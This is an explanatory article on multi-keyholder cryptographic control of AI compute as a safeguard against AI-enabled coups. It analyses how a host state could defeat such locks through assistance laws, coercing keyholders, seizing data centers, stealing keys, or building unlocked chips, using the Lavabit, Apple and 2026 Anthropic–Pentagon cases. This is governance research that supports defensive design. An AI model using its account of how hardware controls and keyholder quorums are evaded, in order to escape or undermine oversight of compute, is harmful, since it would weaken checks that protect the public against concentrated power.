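# Whether multi-keyholder control of AI compute survives state coercion and seizure

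## What multi-keyholder control is and how a state can defeat it

Multi-keyholder control of AI compute is a proposed safeguard for the large data centers that train and run advanced AI. The chips in a data center would work only after several independent parties had approved, each with its own cryptographic key. Neither the company that owns the hardware nor the government of the country where it is located (the host state) could run it alone. This could prevent one person or faction from having sole control of very capable AI. The idea comes from research on AI governance, and no working system exists. Its weakness is that the host state can use courts, police and soldiers to coerce the keyholders or seize the building.

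"Compute" means computing power. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is the easiest of the three to govern. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that an authority can count and withhold, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. Training a leading model takes a cluster of thousands of connected chips, which adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that make it up. Similar hardware then runs copies of the finished model. The largest data centers use too much power and land to hide, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Whoever controls a large cluster decides which models it trains, how many copies it runs and who can use them.

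### The danger of an AI-enabled coup

Multi-keyholder control is meant to guard against the threat that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power over a state, including an established democracy. Even a dictator today depends on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or talk to the press. AI systems that outperform the best human experts could replace those people with a workforce loyal to a single leader. Someone inside an AI project could also build hidden loyalties into its systems. And a few officials or executives could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking or political strategy.

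In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state cites national security to bring all leading AI development under a new government agency, and takes exclusive personal access to its systems. He uses them to win elections by large margins, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. After a staged cyberattack, he invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. The scenario presupposes AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, as the report says.

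Locked compute (hardware that runs only under multi-keyholder control) mainly addresses the problem of exclusive access, because a leader would need other people's signatures to run the cluster. It would help less against a hidden loyalty that the keyholders overlook when they approve a training run, and it would not help against military robots that already carry their own unlocked chips.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power. It still expects safeguards to help, partly because many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only when they see an easy chance, and partly because some safeguards depend on parties the leader cannot overrule. Multi-keyholder control could be one of these safeguards, depending on how much power the leader has over the keyholders. A head of government starts with more ways to pressure them than anyone else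 in the country.

### How an approval would work

A cluster might have nine keyholders, five of whom must approve each job, such as a training run, before the chips will run it. The cluster's operator submits the job with a description from which the keyholders can judge it. Each keyholder who approves uses a private key, which is a secret number, to produce a digital signature for that job. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot forge one. The operator passes the signatures to the cluster, where circuits in the hardware check them, count how many come from different keyholders, and release the job when the count reaches five. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a few lines of pseudocode for such a count, but uses it to approve changes to a chip's rules rather than individual jobs.

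Under an m-of-n rule, any m of the n keyholders can authorize a job. If the rule requires five of nine, any five can also block a job by declining to sign, because the other four are too few to authorize it.

The keyholders can also share one key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes threshold signing, in which n parties each hold a piece of a private key, and a set number of them can sign together without any party ever reconstructing the whole key. Commercial custody services for cryptocurrency already use this method, so the cryptography is fairly mature. Chips already check signatures in secure boot, a common security feature that restricts them to system software approved by a single keyholder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that this keyholder is typically the hardware vendor.

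*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for the on-chip mechanism. Thousands of small security circuits are spread across each chip, and each controls a function the chip needs. A circuit generates a random number, sends it out, and accepts only a license signed for that number, so nobody can record an old license and reuse it. A valid license adds to a stored usage allowance. Each authorized operation subtracts one, and at zero the circuit halts the function it controls. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie leaves open who should decide about licenses, but recommends requiring a quorum of independent parties to use the signing keys, so that the theft of one party's key does not unlock everything.

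### What a keyholder's silence does

A state can fairly easily stop a keyholder from responding, by jailing them or cutting a cable. To obtain a signature, it needs the keyholder's cooperation or the key itself. How a lock behaves under pressure therefore depends a good deal on what happens when a keyholder doesn't respond, which differs between types of key.

A *permission key* is a key without which the hardware does not run. A holder who stays silent withholds one approval, and if enough holders stay silent, the cluster cannot run. A government that arrested all nine keyholders but obtained no approvals from them would have hardware it could not use.

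A *stop key*, commonly called a kill switch, halts hardware that otherwise keeps running. A state can defeat it by silencing the holder or blocking the command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that the owner of a chip controls what information reaches the chip and can block any stop signal. They conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is permission that expires.

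A *periodic license* is permission of that kind. It must be renewed at intervals, and if no renewal arrives, the chips keep working until the license expires and then stop. Longer intervals spare honest operators from outages, but a usurper who takes over the day after a renewal can use the cluster for nearly the whole period. Petrie suggests several days, for example, which leaves time to restore a broken connection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives three months as an example for the related case of rule updates that expire.

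*Weight shares* protect a model instead of a machine. The developer encrypts the weights and splits the decryption key among several holders, enough of whom must cooperate before anyone can run the model. If too many refuse, the model stays unreadable, but the chips can still run another model or train a new one. Refusing also cannot protect the model once somebody has decrypted the weights and copied them elsewhere. Weight shares do need less new hardware than controls built into the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that current hardware can protect weights, whereas full governance built into the chips is not yet available for most of it.

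### From a shared start switch to a quorum of states

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described multi-keyholder control as a way to distribute control over a metaphorical "start switch" for risky training runs. Chips would begin processing only once all the parties had signed the workload, and the parties could allocate large amounts of compute through digital votes and vetoes. They cited as a precedent permissive action links, which require more than one authorized person to unlock a nuclear weapon. They called the proposal speculative and thought that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. They also noted that although shared control makes it harder for one actor to do something drastic alone, it gives every party with a veto great power to block good projects as well as bad ones. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) included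 the same mechanism in a plan for international AI institutions.

Sastry and colleagues suggested government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as keyholders for use within one country. These are sensible choices for stopping a company from starting a reckless training run, but much weaker ones against the head of the government that appoints the regulator and licenses the auditor.

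The 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), by Petrie and colleagues, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, through which everything entering or leaving the chip must pass. This processor could enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, and those rules could require several states to approve a large new training run. Operating licenses could likewise require signatures from all or a majority of a group of governments. Petrie and colleagues are mainly concerned with rivalry between states that do not trust one another. The same arrangement would in effect create a foreign veto, since keyholders outside the host state could keep its cluster from running.

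Much depends on the voting rule. *International Security Applications* favors requiring every one of a small set of major states to sign each rule change, because a powerful state would be unlikely to join a system in which others could outvote it. A majority could still extend the existing rules, so that one holdout could not paralyze the system. The appendix also considers weighted voting, which could restrain a single powerful state but could equally serve a coalition against it. Another variant would accept an operating license from any one of several major states, which protects each of them from being switched off by the others. It offers no protection against a coup in one of those states, because the new ruler can sign his own license.

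Even a well-chosen quorum has only partial information. Petrie and colleagues admit that the hardware cannot show how people will use a result. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same on the chip whether the aim is to repair or exploit them, so the keyholders have to judge intentions from information outside the chip. Sastry and colleagues add that the details keyholders would need may be private or commercially sensitive.

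As of April 2026, multi-keyholder control had no prototype, and nobody had settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories or what should happen when one of them fails to respond. The last gap matters because a system that treats a missing reply as consent after some delay has turned its permission keys into stop keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and puts multiparty control of training runs in the lowest of four classes, "speculative", meaning a conceptual proposal with no clear path to implementation. It rates hardware off-switches one class higher, as needing research and development. The ratings are based on published literature, so they would miss any secret government work.

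### Four routes open to a state

A government that wants the cluster can start by ordering keyholders to sign under a duty of compelled assistance, a legal obligation to help the state access a system or data. If no suitable statute exists, a compliant legislature can pass one. This route suits a leader who practices autocratic legalism, the dismantling of checks on power through formally valid laws and orders. Keyholders chosen for their respect for law may be the most willing to obey. The order applies to anyone who lives, works or keeps assets within the state's jurisdiction, and possibly to people elsewhere if a foreign court agrees to enforce it.

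Officials can also coerce keyholders in person. A company or agency can contest an order through its lawyers for months, but the employee who operates the key has to face the officials directly. Officials can also pressure a keyholder abroad by threatening relatives or staff in the country. Having more keyholders offers some protection because the state has to threaten more people, but publishing their names makes them easier to find.

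A state that seizes the facility partly avoids the need to persuade keyholders. It may requisition a domestic company's data center or expropriate a foreign one, taking the property with or without compensation. Permission keys still work, because possessing the facility doesn't give the state the keyholders' signatures. Stop keys fail almost at once, because soldiers can disconnect the network. Under a periodic license, the state can run the hardware until the license expires. It may also find decrypted weights in the memory of running machines unless the hardware erases them first.

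Finally, a state can bypass the locks or replace the locked machines. It can bypass the locks by stealing keys or physically defeating the circuits. Petrie treats a nation-state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a harder case than the covert private project that the design chiefly addresses. To replace the machines, a state can assemble unlocked hardware from older, newly made or altered chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to produce chips could gradually leave any agreement by making them without the locks. Even perfectly loyal keyholders can hold out no longer than the state's replacement time, which is the time it needs to assemble equivalent compute in this way.

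### Counting the keyholders within reach

Whether a state uses compulsion or coercion, it must collect enough signatures to reach the quorum, so its chance of success depends on where the keyholders are. Under the 5-of-9 rule, if the host state can obtain a signature from every keyholder within its reach, five such keyholders give it a quorum regardless of what the four abroad do. With only four within reach, it needs one more signature from any of the five abroad. If each of those five yields with probability 0.2, independently of the others, all five refuse with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, and the state succeeds with probability of about 0.67.

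With only one keyholder within reach, the state needs at least four of the eight abroad. The chance of that is about 6%, which is the sum, for j from 4 to 8, of C(8, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(8−j), where C(8, j) is the number of ways to choose j keyholders from eight.

| Keyholders within the state's reach | Signatures needed from abroad | Chance that the state reaches five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 100% |
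| 4 | 1 of 5 | 67% |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 34% |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 15% |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 6% |
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 2% |

The numbers are illustrative, and 0.2 is a guess, because no data exist from which to estimate how often a keyholder for AI compute would give way. The pattern is more informative than the values. In this example, the state still has a two-in-three chance of success when a bare majority of keyholders are abroad, so that arrangement is a weaker foreign veto than it sounds.

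Designers could raise the threshold. Under a 7-of-9 rule, a state with four keyholders within reach also needs three of the five abroad, and its chance of getting enough keys falls from 67% to about 6%. But any three keyholders can then block the cluster, compared with five under a 5-of-9 rule, so a few lost keys or a few governments with a grievance could shut down legitimate work.

The state's chances also improve with time. Suppose it can press the keyholders abroad in three separate rounds, each keyholder has the same 0.2 chance of yielding in each round, and those who yield keep cooperating. Each of them then yields at some point with probability 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. For the state with one keyholder within reach, the chance of success rises from 6% to about 61%.

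The weakest assumption in the calculation is that keyholders yield independently. One law can reach several of them at once, for example if they are subsidiaries of the same parent company or if their countries enforce each other's court orders. One threat, such as the loss of a military guarantee or of access to a large market, can move several governments together. In the extreme case, the keyholders abroad all yield together with probability 0.2 and otherwise all refuse. The state with one keyholder within reach then succeeds 20% of the time instead of 6%. The odds for the state with four fall from 67% to 20%, because it no longer gets five separate chances at the one signature it lacks. Common pressure therefore most weakens the arrangements that seem safest when independence is assumed, those with nearly all their keyholders abroad. A foreign company with staff, servers or large sales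 in the host state may also count as within reach, so a keyholder's address is a poor guide.

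## Apple, Lavabit and the laws that compel a keyholder to unlock

A state that wants a keyholder's signature can begin with a court order or an official notice, which takes little effort and gives the keyholder a lawful reason to cooperate. No government is known to have served one on a keyholder for AI compute. The closest cases involve companies that had the means to read encrypted data or could build them. These cases are a good guide to how firms behave under an order and how hard courts press them, but a weaker guide to the law, because the officials wanted to read information, whereas a usurper would want to run a machine.

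### Lavabit hands over its keys, 2013

Ladar Levison founded and ran Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 the FBI was investigating one user, Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency. On June 28 a federal court in Virginia ordered Lavabit to help collect his metadata (records of who wrote to whom and when), under a statute on devices that log communications. Lavabit encrypted its connections, so the FBI asked for its private keys, which also protected every other customer. On July 16 the court issued a warrant for the keys under the Stored Communications Act. Levison offered to extract Snowden's metadata himself, but prosecutors turned him down because they wanted it in real time.

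On August 2 Levison delivered the keys as 11 pages of tiny print, and the FBI would have had to retype 2,560 characters to use them. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable electronic copy. He gave in after two days, and on August 8 he closed the service. A secrecy order prevented him from telling his customers why. In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding because Levison had failed to raise his main objections in time. The court did not decide whether the government may demand a key that exposes all of a firm's customers.

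By closing Lavabit, Levison left the FBI with keys to a service that no longer carried mail. A keyholder for a cluster can resign, but that is a weaker protest. If one of nine keyholders resigns and the rule still requires five signatures, the state can seek them from the remaining eight. If the host state has a say in choosing the replacement, the resignation helps the state.

### The FBI's order to Apple, 2016

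The FBI's dispute with Apple was mainly about whether a court could make the company sign software to help unlock an iPhone. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used. Too many wrong passcodes might have erased its data. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this protection and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which allows federal courts to issue orders in support of their existing jurisdiction, and here the order supported a search warrant. In 1977 the Supreme Court had applied the act to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialed numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was, and whether the government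 had another way to get what it needed.

Apple did not have the passcode and could not read the phone. But an iPhone accepts only system software that carries Apple's digital signature, so software written by the FBI's own programmers would not have run without Apple's help. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software. It argued that the order went beyond the act, and that forcing it to write code was forcing it to speak. In a brief that March, prosecutors replied that if Apple preferred, they could ask for its source code and private signing key instead, and they cited the Lavabit case to suggest that a court could order Apple to hand them over.

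No court ruled on that suggestion. In Brooklyn, a judge refused a similar order in a drug case on February 29, partly because Congress had considered such a power and had not granted it. In California, the government dropped its case on March 28, once the FBI had paid an outside party to break into the phone. Apple faced no sanction. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) notes that this left open whether a government can require a company to give this kind of help. A state with physical possession of a cluster would also have the choice between compelling a keyholder and breaking in by technical means.

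### Britain's notices to Apple, 2025 to 2026

Apple offers an optional iCloud feature, Advanced Data Protection, that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices. Apple never holds those keys, so it cannot read the data even when served with a lawful request, according to The Record. In January 2025, the UK government gave Apple a technical capability notice, according to the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025). This is an order from the home secretary to maintain or build the ability to assist with surveillance warrants. The order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

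Apple could either build the access or stop offering the feature in Britain, and it began withdrawing the feature in February 2025. For British users without it, Apple keeps the keys to backups, photos, notes and several other kinds of data, so it can answer legal requests for that data, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order as Britons Lose Access*. Messages and video calls remained end-to-end encrypted. The government therefore gained much of the access it wanted to British accounts even though Apple refused to build a back door, but it gained no new access to accounts elsewhere.

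American pressure seems to have done more than Apple's lawyers to narrow the order. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges who heard the latest stage of the case, recount the events. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, and quoted senior British figures as saying Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. EFF notes that the new order reportedly applies only to British users.

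The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second in July 2026, and on November 19 the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the ruling settled only this point. Whether the notice is lawful is still undecided, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Advanced Data Protection was still unavailable in Britain after the ruling, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. No penalty against Apple has become public.

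### Five assistance laws compared

Keyholders could include chip companies, cloud providers, auditors, universities and foreign ministries, and the assistance laws do not apply equally to all of them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 authorizes notices like the one Apple received, and its Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) authorizes orders to disclose a key. Australia passed its Assistance and Access Act in December 2018. The US CLOUD Act of March 2018 extended American orders for stored data to servers abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 imposes a general duty to help the intelligence services.

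| Law | Who can receive an order | To do what | Secrecy | Penalty for refusal | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (technical capability notice) | Telecommunications and postal operators | Keep or build the ability to help with surveillance warrants, including removing encryption they applied | Recipient and staff may tell nobody without the home secretary's permission | Injunction, with contempt of court for defying it | Firms abroad can receive notices, but British courts can enforce them only for interception and communications data |
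| RIPA (key disclosure) | Anyone believed to hold a key to data that the authorities have or expect to get | Make the data readable or disclose the key | Where the notice requires it, with up to five years in prison for tipping off | Up to two years in prison, or five in some cases | None stated |
| Australia, Assistance and Access Act | Communications providers, defined to include many software and device makers | Give help they can already give, or build a new capability | Up to five years in prison for disclosure | About A$10 million for a company and A$50,000 for a person, at 2018 rates | Providers abroad with users in Australia, with a defense if foreign law forbids compliance there |
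| US, CLOUD Act | Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction | Hand over data they possess or control | A court can forbid them to tell the customer | Contempt of court | Data on servers anywhere |
| China, National Intelligence Law | All organizations and citizens | Support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work | They must keep what they learn secret | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution | No territorial limit in the text |

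A cloud company with British customers probably counts as a telecommunications operator, but a university that holds one signing key for a cluster probably does not, so the home secretary could not send it the kind of notice that Apple received. RIPA is not limited to telecommunications operators. Refusing to disclose a key under RIPA carries up to two years in prison, or five where national security or child indecency is involved, according to Open Rights Group's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000/Part III*.

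Australia's law bars the government from making a provider build a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. A master key that opened the locks on every chip of one model would presumably be such a weakness, but a signature on one job would not, because the lock would still work for every other job. The limit therefore protects the chipmaker better than the keyholder. The Australian parliament passed the law 11 weeks after its introduction, so a keyholder cannot count on gaps in a statute lasting long.

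The CLOUD Act requires providers to hand over data but gives them no new duty to decrypt it. It matters most for where keyholders store their data. If a European keyholder kept a weight share with an American cloud company, a US warrant could force the company to hand it over, even if the server were in Frankfurt. The data would be unreadable if the keyholder had encrypted the share first and kept the key. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Microsoft and Amazon let customers keep their own keys in this way.

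China's law is the broadest of the five, and lawyers disagree about how much it requires. Lawyers for the telecommunications company Huawei argued in 2018 that it does not oblige firms to plant back doors. Critics reply that a company has no independent court to enforce any limit, which seems to matter more for a keyholder.

### "We are unable to comply"

Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that when the authorities ask for a user's data covered by Advanced Data Protection, Apple can truthfully respond that it has no technical means of providing it. The state can respond with a technical capability notice, which obliges the firm to acquire those means. Lacking the key can therefore protect a company against a warrant, but it offers much less protection against a government that can order changes to the product.

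A keyholder cannot make even the first argument, because it holds its key in order to sign. Under any rule that requires several signatures, it could truthfully say that it cannot unlock the cluster alone. But a government can order each keyholder to provide one signature, which each is able to do. Apple was in a similar position in 2016, since it could not read the phone but could sign software that would help the FBI read it.

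Designers could make a keyholder less able to comply with an order by restricting what its key can do. A keyholder might store its key in a sealed device that signs only after publishing the job and waiting a week, or only when a colleague in another country also approves. If an official demanded an immediate signature, the keyholder could truthfully say it was unable to provide one. This protection lasts only if the keyholder cannot change the device's rules, since otherwise the official can order the change. But rules that nobody can change could also delay a legitimate signature in an emergency.

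A keyholder could take the more drastic step of destroying the key. This would probably be lawful before any order arrives, unless the keyholder had promised to keep the key. A keyholder who did so after an order would risk a contempt finding or prosecution. In a 5-of-9 scheme, destroying five keys would also permanently lock both legitimate users and a usurper out of the cluster.

### Whether a signature can be compelled like a decryption key

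Existing law treats weight shares and signing keys differently. A weight share cannot decrypt data alone, but it fits RIPA's definition of a key, which includes anything that opens data "with or without other keys". Under RIPA, a person who cannot make the data readable without a key that somebody else holds must still disclose any key they have. The authorities must already have the encrypted weights or expect to get them, but a state that has seized the data center meets this condition.

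Permission keys have better protection on paper. RIPA exempts from disclosure any key that is intended only for generating electronic signatures and has never been used for anything else. A British keyholder should therefore never encrypt anything with its permission key, because even one encrypted email would lose it the exemption. The exemption covers only disclosure of the key and leaves open whether another law could order the holder to sign.

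Most of the laws in the table are poorly suited to such an order. A technical capability notice has to support surveillance warrants, and approving a training run does not give the police access to anyone's messages. The CLOUD Act concerns stored data. An order under the All Writs Act has to assist a court proceeding. Britain's national security notice is more worrying, since it can require a telecommunications operator to take steps that the home secretary considers necessary for national security. Part 9 of the Investigatory Powers Act makes conduct that the notice requires lawful for all purposes. The campaign group Privacy International warned in *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that notices under the regime could require operators to send false security updates. Devices typically accept an update only with the right signature, so such a notice would compel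 the operator to sign. In the United States, a government that wanted a workload approved would more likely use an economic power such as the Defense Production Act.

An American keyholder could also appeal to the Constitution. Lu argues that government access to customers' encrypted data through a compute provider may be an unconstitutional search under the Fourth Amendment. She also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools violates the First Amendment, because it compels the provider to speak through code. She accepts that the government can require reports of objective measures such as processing power or training time.

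Neither of Lu's arguments transfers easily to a signature. Signing a job reveals nothing about anyone, so search law barely applies, though it might help if officials ordered a keyholder to hand over customers' data from its reviews. The compelled-speech argument depends on the creative work of writing software, and signing requires none. A keyholder would also find it harder than Apple to argue that complying is a heavy burden, because signing takes the press of a button rather than weeks of engineering.

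A keyholder could make a better speech argument from what the signature means. If the scheme's rules define it as a declaration that the keyholder has examined the job and approves of it, then forcing a keyholder to sign a job they don't approve of forces them to make a false statement. EFF made a similar argument in 2016, claiming that the order would make Apple vouch for code that Apple considered dangerous. American courts are generally hostile to forced professions of belief, and in 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not make children salute the flag. No court has decided whether this protection covers a keyholder's signature, and a judge might see the signature as a technical step with no message or find that national security justifies compelling it. The privilege against self-incrimination would rarely help, since companies do not have it and an individual keyholder would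 usually have committed no crime.

### What secrecy orders do to the other keyholders

Multi-keyholder control depends partly on keyholders noticing when one of them is under pressure, so that they can refuse to sign or raise the alarm. Secrecy orders are designed to prevent that. A company that receives a technical capability notice, and its staff, may not disclose the notice's existence to anyone without the home secretary's permission. According to a letter from two members of the US Congress, quoted by Carmichael and colleagues, Britain let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff but prohibited it from discussing the matter further with Congress. A host state could likewise allow a keyholder to inform a friendly government but not the other keyholders.

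Apple's notice became public anyway. The *Washington Post* reported it on February 7, 2025, and British customers could see that they had lost a feature. *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026) reports that the tribunal inferred the government had itself authorized briefings to the press. Official confirmation came only 21 months after the *Post*'s report. In February 2026, the UK information commissioner still allowed the Home Office to refuse to say whether it held any information about a notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

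A coerced signature would be harder to detect than a withdrawn feature, because it is mathematically identical to a willing one. Suppose a state secretly orders five keyholders in a 5-of-9 scheme to approve a job. Each may believe it is the only one that received an order. If each independently has a 10% chance of leaking the order, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. At 30% each, it is about 83%. Schemes that require more signatures are therefore harder to coerce secretly. But the other four keyholders cannot block the job even if they learn of the leak, because five signatures are enough.

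Some keyholders might regularly publish a warrant canary, a statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop when they receive one. It is unsettled whether a US court could force a company to keep publishing the statement once it is false. Britain's key-disclosure law, Part III of RIPA, gives keyholders slightly more room to warn others. A person accused of tipping off has a defense if the disclosure came entirely from software designed to indicate that a key is no longer secure, and if they could not reasonably have prevented it. A device that automatically alerted the other keyholders whenever someone copied its key might qualify. It would not detect an order to sign, because the key never leaves the device when it signs.

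Keyholders can act on a suspicion in time only if the rules let them. One possibility is to publish every approved job a few days before it runs and let any single keyholder suspend it briefly. The four uncoerced keyholders could then delay the job while they questioned the others or alerted a court. But any keyholder could also briefly block legitimate work, so a state that controlled even one of them could disrupt a cluster abroad.

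## Anthropic and Nvidia in 2026: pressure under the Defense Production Act

A state that wants to use a machine, rather than read data, can turn to a law like the US Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private companies for national defense. In February 2026, officials threatened to use it against Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, because the company would not lift two limits on military use. Anthropic relied on contract terms and the model's training instead of a cryptographic lock, so it was not strictly a keyholder. But it was refusing to let a government run an AI system for certain purposes, which makes the dispute closer to multi-keyholder control than any case about encrypted data.

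### The ultimatum of February 24

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company would not allow the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without human involvement, or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon originally accepted these limits, as law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*. In January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use."

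On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday to accept the new terms. The Associated Press reported that officials threatened to cancel the contract and raised two harsher options. They could invoke the Defense Production Act to use Claude without the company's approval, or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of military contracts. These two options conflict, since invoking the Act would imply that the military can't do without Claude, while the supply-chain label would imply that Claude is too risky to use. On Thursday the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, mentioned only cancellation and the label, and set the deadline at 5:01 p.m. the next day.

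The Pentagon said it had no interest in either of the prohibited uses. It objected to a supplier deciding which uses were allowed, and Parnell wrote that "we will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of its operations. A government could object to a keyholder's veto for the same reason, even if it had no plans to run the jobs the keyholder would refuse.

Anthropic did not give in. That Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its tools, and Hegseth soon applied the label. The military still used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

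### What the act allows

The original act had seven titles. Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, including one that allowed the president to requisition property.

Title I contains the act's main power to compel companies, and Rozenshtein thinks it is probably what Hegseth was threatening to use. Under it, the president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the government used the act to prioritize contracts for food, bottled water and repairs to the electrical system. Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

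*Title III* provides money, such as loans and purchase commitments, to expand production of critical goods. Trump used the act's financial incentives for oil production and refining on October 22, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A president cannot use Title III to make anyone sign, but could use it to pay for chips without locks.

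*Title VII* contains supporting powers, including the power to demand information. President Biden used that power in 2023 to make AI companies report on training runs and safety tests, in an order that Trump later revoked. A usurper could use it to find out how a cluster's locks work and who holds the keys. Title VII also protects people who obey an order under the act from liability for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. An American court might therefore refuse to make keyholders pay a penalty they had agreed to for signing under pressure.

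Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. A defense bill passed in December 2025 moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On September 2, Trump signed a stopgap law that funds the government through December 11 and extends various other programs, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends the act to the same date, about ten weeks past its previous expiry, and leaves its powers unchanged.

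A longer renewal has wide support. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would revise the act and, among other changes, emphasize public health events in its definition of national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Representative Hill proposed extending the act to 2031 in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Any lapse would therefore probably be short, and a keyholder should not count on one. The act's protection from liability does not expire with its other provisions.

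### The same product or a changed one

Rozenshtein argues that the legality of a Title I order to Anthropic would depend on what the government demanded. If it demanded the current Claude without the contract's limits on use, he considers the law contested, because the government could say it was ordering an existing product and Anthropic could reply that Claude without limits would be a new product, one it does not sell. He treats an order to retrain Claude to remove restraints built into the model as the more extreme possibility.

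The description matters because a company can resist an order for something it does not already produce, or on terms it considers unreasonable, according to experts who spoke to the Associated Press. One of them, Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said the government has never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something it considers unsafe.

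The same distinction helps to sort the orders that a keyholder might receive.

| Demand on a keyholder | Closest demand on Anthropic | Keyholder's best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a job that meets the scheme's criteria | Supply Claude on the agreed terms | Almost none |
| Sign a job that the keyholder has rejected | Supply Claude without limits on its use | The keyholder's service is reviewing jobs, and a signature that ignores the review is a different service |
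| Change the lock so that one signature is enough | Retrain Claude | The keyholder does not make that product |
| Hand over the private key | Hand over the model's weights | The keyholder supplies signatures, not keys |

A usurper would most likely demand a signature on a rejected job. In one respect the government's case would be stronger than it was against Anthropic, because the keyholder makes every signature the same way, with the same key. A judge could easily conclude that the keyholder already supplies what the government wants. The keyholder would have to show that it provides judgment and that the signature only reports the result. Rules that made a signature invalid without a favorable review would support this argument in court, although the chips would still accept a signature made without one.

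The act may cover even a keyholder that says it sells nothing. It applies to services ancillary to the use of a product, which arguably include approving jobs on a chip, and the president can direct an order to anyone he finds capable of filling it. The Pentagon could also place a priority order for computing time with the cluster's operator. Commerce Department rules require a company with such an order to pass the priority on to the suppliers it needs, so the operator might have to place priority orders for the keyholders' signatures.

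The Defense Production Act is least suited to ordering someone to change the lock, and most keyholders would be unable to obey such an order anyway. The chip's manufacturer may be able to, if it signs the software that the chip runs. If a design protects nine keyholders from pressure but lets the manufacturer replace that software, the manufacturer is an easier target for the government.

### A supplier's refusal as a security risk

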